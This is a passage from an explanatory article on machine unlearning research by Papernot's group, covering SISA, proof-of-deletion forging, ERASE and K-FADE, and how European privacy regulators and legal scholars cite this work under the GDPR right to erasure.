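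Bourtoule and colleagues cited published figures from Google to argue that deletion requests are rare, at around one per million records. Even at that rate, SISA would save less computation on a very large dataset, because the saving depends on the number of requests per shard. A billion records would produce 1,000 requests, and a batch of that size would almost certainly reach all 20 shards. A company with that much data could use more shards, provided each still held enough examples to train a good model.

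### Rare classes and requests that depend on the model

In 2023, Koch and Soll objected that SISA harms minority classes. The original SISA experiments may explain why, since accuracy fell when shards had fewer examples per class. If the data is split into 20 shards, a class with 10,000 examples has about 500 in each, but a class with 100 has only about five.

A refinement in the original paper could make this worse. If the company can predict who will ask for deletion, it can put those people's records in a few small shards, so that most requests affect little data. But people a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to ask, which would concentrate their records in the smallest shards, where models learn least. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledged that such grouping might harm fairness and left the question to future work.

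Yan and colleagues later split the data by class instead of at random, which reduced the overall loss of accuracy, according to *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). Because that result is an average, accuracy on rare classes may not have improved.

The standard analysis also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the model's behavior, but people may ask for deletion because of a model's decision about them. Gupta and colleagues pointed this out in 2021 and modified SISA to handle such requests, as Mercuri and colleagues report.

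### Why a model cannot prove deletion

A company that correctly unlearns a record still cannot prove it by showing its model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Papernot's lab, showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Each gradient step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A dishonest company can therefore try to replace each batch in its training log that contains the record with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update. The altered log describes a plausible training run that never used the record but still ends in the original model. The lab called this forging. Thudi and colleagues proved that such replacements exist for ordinary batch training under realistic assumptions, and found them for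 standard models and datasets.

Forging undermines any definition of approximate unlearning that requires only that the weights be close to those of a model trained without the record, because a company could satisfy such a definition by doing nothing. Exact unlearning is still well defined because it concerns the procedure, but a log cannot prove that the company followed that procedure. Unlike a thief who has only the finished weights, the company has the genuine log and needs to alter only some of the steps.

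The replacement batches match the original updates only approximately, so a stricter check might catch a particular forgery, but how strict the check should be is unsettled. Thudi and colleagues concluded that outsiders need to audit the process itself, and suggested cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as described, an approach Chandrasekaran and Papernot took in 2025. Without an audit or such a proof, SISA's guarantee depends on trusting the company, which the original definition assumed was honest.

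### Does exact unlearning reach language models?

So far, SISA has been applied only to the data used to adapt a language model to a task. It is probably too expensive for the much larger body of text used in the model's initial training. Hayes and colleagues explain that a company would have to train a whole set of large models and run all of them for every answer, unless it made each one much smaller. Deletion requests scattered across the shards could still require as much computation as full retraining.

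Adaptation is easier to unlearn because it doesn't have to change the model's weights. In in-context learning, a company puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model infers the task from them. To unlearn an example, the company only has to choose the prompt's examples as if that one had never been available. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to do this called ERASE, which sorts the available examples into clusters and puts the one nearest each cluster's centre in the prompt. It also rounds the centres to points on a grid, so deleting one example rarely moves them. The expected amount of computation per deletion therefore doesn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset.

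On several of 15 difficult language tasks, ERASE was about as accurate as fine-tuning with SISA, but results varied widely between tasks and nobody could predict where it would do well. It also makes every query more expensive, because the model has to read the examples each time. On a task about sports, retraining an ordinary fine-tuned model after a deletion took about 71 trillion arithmetic operations. ERASE needed almost none, but with two examples in the prompt each query took 20.7 billion operations instead of 7.0 billion. The extra cost cancels the saving after:

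71 trillion / (20.7 billion − 7.0 billion) ≈ 5,200 queries

ERASE therefore takes less compute only if the service receives fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request. A busy service with few deletion requests would do better to fine-tune and retrain. The published version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2025), still describes exact unlearning in deep learning as an open problem.

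Approximate methods need less computation, but they may protect people less than published tests suggest. Researchers often test them with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Many studies use the same attack for every record, but Hayes and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Papernot, tailored the attack to each record by comparing models that had unlearned it with models that were never trained on it. On an image classifier and a language model, this stronger test showed that many methods gave less protection than they had appeared to, or none. With two leading methods, unlearning also increased the leak for more than half of the remaining training examples, so deleting one person's data can expose someone else's.

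The group's 2026 work has a different purpose. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tried to stop a model from producing unwanted text, such as information useful for making biological weapons, while changing its other answers as little as possible. Each step of their method, K-FADE, is:

w ← w + η G⁻¹ ∇L_F(w)

L_F is a loss on the unwanted text. The plus sign means the step increases this loss, so the model gets worse at producing that text. G measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the model's answers on text it should still handle well, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the step small in directions that would disturb those answers. The number of entries in the full G is the square of the number of weights, far too many to store, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

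Eight steps of K-FADE on Zephyr-7B, an open language model, cut its score on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons from 64.3% to 30.1%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than either. The model still produced gibberish on some texts about virology and genetics. Later fine-tuning also weakened the unlearning, although the developer could often restore some of the effect with little computation by reapplying the same weight change.

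McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their method, K-FADE, and say it is not meant for cases where people withdraw their data. K-FADE is designed to keep the model useful, whereas a company that honours a withdrawal has to remove the data's influence even if the model gets worse.

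## Citations in privacy policy and on the right to be forgotten

Papernot's work on unlearning has reached European privacy regulators mainly through one report by an outside expert. Lawyers and computer scientists have also used this work to argue about how far a company must go to remove someone's data from a trained model.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data deleted without undue delay by the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process it. In its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data that the controller no longer needs. It also lists five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations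 and scientific research. A controller normally has one month to respond, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A controller can delete a person's row from a database, but a trained model has no such row, because every example has affected the weights and no particular weights belong to one person. This raises the legal questions of whether the model itself contains personal data and what would count as erasing it. On the first question, the European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. What would count as erasure is still in dispute.

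### Shrishak's report for the Board

The clearest use of the group's work in a policy document is in Kris Shrishak's report *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, which cites four works that Papernot co-authored. The European Data Protection Board commissioned the report, which Shrishak submitted in March 2024, and published it in January 2025. A disclaimer states that the views are Shrishak's and do not necessarily reflect the Board's official position.

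Shrishak defines erasure strictly, as deleting both the training data and its influence on the model. Shrishak credits the SISA paper for the report's list of four obstacles to removing that influence: nobody knows exactly how one data point changes a deep network's weights, training involves random choices, each update depends on the earlier ones, and the learning algorithm can settle on any of many solutions. For the point about random choices, Shrishak also cites a 2023 paper by Jagielski, Papernot and others on how models forget memorised examples.

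The report describes full retraining as effective but very expensive for large models. It calls SISA, one of the alternatives, "currently the best-known approach" and explains it in more detail than any other method. It warns that design choices of this kind may reduce performance but gives no figures, so a regulator reading it would not learn how much accuracy SISA lost on ImageNet.

Shrishak also suggests putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted in one shard. The report later cites Koch and Soll's finding that SISA harms minority classes, but doesn't mention that grouping data this way could worsen the harm. Koch and Soll published their criticism at SaTML, the conference Papernot co-founded.

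Shrishak's report cites *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), another paper from Papernot's group, to argue that unlearning is still necessary with differential privacy, because each record keeps some influence on the model.

Shrishak then offers a compromise in which the controller deletes the person's record from its dataset at once but keeps the differentially private model until enough requests have accumulated, then retrains. The number of requests matters because the privacy guarantee is weaker for a group of records than for one. Changing k records can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε), so at ε = 0.1 the maximum factor rises from about 1.1 for one record to about 148 for fifty. The compromise is practical, but it lets deleted records keep some influence on the model until it is retrained, which is hard to reconcile with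 the report's strict definition of erasure.

Shrishak uses the fourth work, Thudi and colleagues' paper on forging, to argue that no one can tell from a model's weights whether approximate unlearning has worked. Thudi and colleagues called for outside audits, but Shrishak recommends that developers log changes to their models. The logs would help developers carry out deletions but would not prove that they had done so.

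### The French regulator's guidance

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is more lenient. Its page *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, dated 5 January 2026, cites none of the group's papers. It refers readers to Shrishak's report for the principles and limits of unlearning, so it draws on the group's work only indirectly. It does not name SISA, and its example of a promising technique is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to the weights.

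The CNIL accepts that the right to erasure applies to a model unless the model is anonymous. Large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because users can extract personal data from them. But the controller may weigh the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and feasibility of a remedy. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly describes the roles of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model built for insurers reveals how much a person received for a claim. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the person had not objected to being in the training data.

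The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy where it is proportionate. Controllers may batch requests and retrain periodically, using output filters in the meantime if the next training run falls after the legal deadline. Batching suits full retraining better than SISA, which loses most of its computational saving on large batches.

If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filters that people cannot easily get around. It prefers a general rule, such as detecting and replacing personal data in any answer, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist can change the pattern of a model's answers enough to reveal who is on it. To avoid the problem altogether, the CNIL asks developers to anonymise their training data, or at least make sure the finished model is anonymous. Shrishak's strongest recommendation is also to use only anonymised data.

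The CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, controllers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. An exact unlearning method that needs less computation would therefore strengthen people's claims without any change in the law.

### Official documents with no clear link

The main text of the EDPB's February 2026 report does not cite Papernot's group or discuss AI models or unlearning. The report covers a survey by 32 authorities of 764 controllers, many of which had more basic problems, such as untrained staff or no written procedure for handling requests. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, which fits SISA's assumption that requests are rare. But more than half the respondents were public bodies, so the survey provides little evidence about AI companies.

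The Board accepts that altering a back-up may be unwise, and in that case expects the controller to record erasure requests and apply them if it restores the data. A developer could treat a model similarly, recording requests and applying them at the next training run. The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a back-up, stays in use in the meantime.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the kind of guarantee that PATE provides. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, since differential privacy is older than PATE and has many other uses.

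### Removal and suppression

Retraining and filtering, the CNIL's two remedies, achieve different things, but unlearning researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish them in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The paper's 37 authors work in computer science, law and policy, and include Papernot and two former members of his group, Choquette-Choo and Shumailov.

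An extended version of the paper defines removal as eliminating the effect of chosen training data on the weights. Retraining and SISA do this. Suppression makes a model less likely to produce certain content, or stops the surrounding system from showing it. Most methods that researchers call unlearning for generative models only suppress outputs, even those that change the weights, such as K-FADE.

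Suppressing information cannot replace removing it, because the information may still be in the weights and an unusual prompt may bring it out. If a law requires a developer to remove particular training data, a filter would probably not be enough.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a company that retrains a model without one person's records. The model has still learned from many similar people, so a user who supplies the person's address and demographic details may get an answer that reveals something about that person's health. The person's privacy would suffer even though the company had met the definition of exact unlearning.

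Cooper and colleagues also ask how to decide what to remove. To make an image model forget Spiderman, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him that it can find, but photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would work better but ruin much else. A filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the complete system would still need information about him.

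They doubt that unlearning will ever bring full legal compliance, and want judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for what a developer's best efforts can achieve. Their argument is mostly conceptual. It shows that removal can fail to prevent a harmful output, but not how often this happens, and they accept that removal may make such outputs less likely. SISA still does what Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to do, but Papernot, who helped create it, has now co-written a paper arguing that this is often not what people need.

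### Must the influence be zero?

Article 17 may cover trained models as well as training data. Machine learning researchers often assume it does, but Cooper and colleagues note that this is still under debate, and they consider it an extreme reading that one request could require deleting a whole model. Juliussen and colleagues came close to that reading in 2023, arguing that people can demand full retraining because no other unlearning method has a proven guarantee. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast this argument with the CNIL's view that high costs can justify a refusal.

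Juliussen and colleagues' premise is too strong as a general claim, because SISA offers the same guarantee with less retraining. But a company has to adopt SISA before it trains the model. For a large model already trained in the ordinary way, full retraining is usually the only exact way to remove data, so in practice their argument applies to most models now in use.

Whether a remaining trace of someone's data violates the right to be forgotten depends on what the right is for. If it protects people from exposure, a trace that nobody can extract does no harm. The CNIL's test for anonymity supports this view, and a model with a strong differential privacy guarantee might pass it even though every record keeps a little influence. If the right gives people control over how others use their data, a company violates it by continuing to benefit from withdrawn data, however small the trace. Hutson,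 Whitney and Conrad (2026) lean towards this second view in *Forget Me Not?*, arguing that people lose meaningful control when their data continues to shape a model's output, even indirectly.

The CNIL's approach is easier to apply to existing models, but a company that makes no provision for deletion also makes retraining expensive, and can then cite the expense to refuse. Shrishak treats design choices that make deletion easier as part of data protection by design, which the GDPR requires. This reading would limit that excuse.

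Grasshoff and colleagues identify another way companies could refuse requests. The CNIL accepts that a controller usually cannot find all of one person's data inside a model. A controller could therefore claim that it cannot identify the person and reject the request without considering cost. Grasshoff and colleagues call this a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret it too broadly.

### Scholars who see more use for unlearning

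Hutson and colleagues, writing in a Columbia University law journal, accept most of Cooper and colleagues' criticisms but see unlearning as a useful partial remedy. They would combine it with less data collection, differential privacy and close oversight. Companies would use exact methods for legally significant deletion requests and cheaper filters for everyday safety. Regulators would order targeted unlearning in some cases and deletion of the whole model when the harm is more serious.

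They support this with evidence that deletion is becoming practical. In tests on image collections, Yan and colleagues' method of dividing data by class cut deletion time from almost 45 minutes to about three. Deletion is harder for language models. Hutson and colleagues cite a model with seven billion parameters whose original training took 184,000 hours of processor time. An approximate method made it "forget" the Harry Potter books in about one hour, but without the guarantee that retraining would give. This difference in time explains why companies prefer the faster methods.

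The article relies heavily on Papernot's group, citing both the SISA paper and Thudi and colleagues many times, but it overstates what SISA can prove. Hutson and colleagues write that repeating a deletion on the same shard always produces the same weights, so an auditor with the old and new models could confirm the deletion, but ordinary training is not that repeatable. Bourtoule and colleagues had made the more modest suggestion that authorities could audit the code. If lawmakers rely on the article's version, they may expect a check on the models alone to settle whether a company has complied.

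In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, the Cambridge computer scientists Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) think the EU's AI Act may be a better reason to develop unlearning than the right to be forgotten is. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, and developers could use unlearning to remove mislabelled or poisoned data. They identify six possible uses, which also include reducing bias and complying with copyright law.

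Some of these uses avoid the dispute over zero influence. A developer who wants better accuracy can measure whether it has improved, and doesn't need to prove that every trace of the bad data is gone. Finding the bad data may be harder, and some studies suggest that removing only part of it can backfire. Marino and colleagues cite Thudi and colleagues among those who question the standard definition of unlearning. They call for more research and clearer law before anyone relies on unlearning for compliance.

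### Models built from other models

Most of this debate concerns one company and one model. Grasshoff and colleagues at Karlstad University in Sweden examined what happens when others have adapted the model and passed it on. They call these adapted models "models in the dark" because the people whose data they contain, and often the original developer, don't know they exist. Companies in such a chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

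The developer's duties depend on how it shared the model. If it runs the model only as an online service, it can update its own copy. If it gave the model to particular customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL would also have the developer supply an updated model and, if necessary, require customers by contract to use it. If the developer published the model, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone, since people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

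Even if a developer perfectly deletes data from the original model, the data remains in every model that others have already derived from it. Releasing a corrected version also creates a risk, because someone with both versions can compare them to infer what the developer removed.

Grasshoff and colleagues cite the SISA paper three times, only for its account of why unlearning is difficult. Shrishak used the paper both for that account and for SISA as a solution.

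### Papernot's work on regulation

Papernot has also studied the role of regulators. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance*, which Shrishak cites on differential privacy, includes a "trusted arbitrator" among the parties involved in a machine learning system. The arbitrator could be a legal agency that checks whether a deployed model complies with the GDPR.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Papernot co-authored, treats the relationship between a company that builds a model and two regulators, one for privacy and one for fairness, as a game. The regulators set penalties for the company if it misses their targets. The company ignores the penalties if they are too low, and may decide not to build the model if they are too high. The method looks for outcomes in which nobody can do better on one goal without doing worse on another.

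In a simulation with a gender classifier, a privacy regulator could enforce an ε that was 4.0 lower on average if it announced its required guarantee before the company chose its own. That reduction divides the worst-case factor e^ε by about 55. The simulation concerned differential privacy, where a company can calculate ε from its training procedure, but Article 17 of the GDPR gives regulators no comparable number to announce.

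Penalties also work only if the regulator can detect a breach. Yaghini and Papernot address this problem in their 2025 paper on regulation as a principal-agent problem. A failure to delete data is especially hard to detect, because the company can forge its training log.
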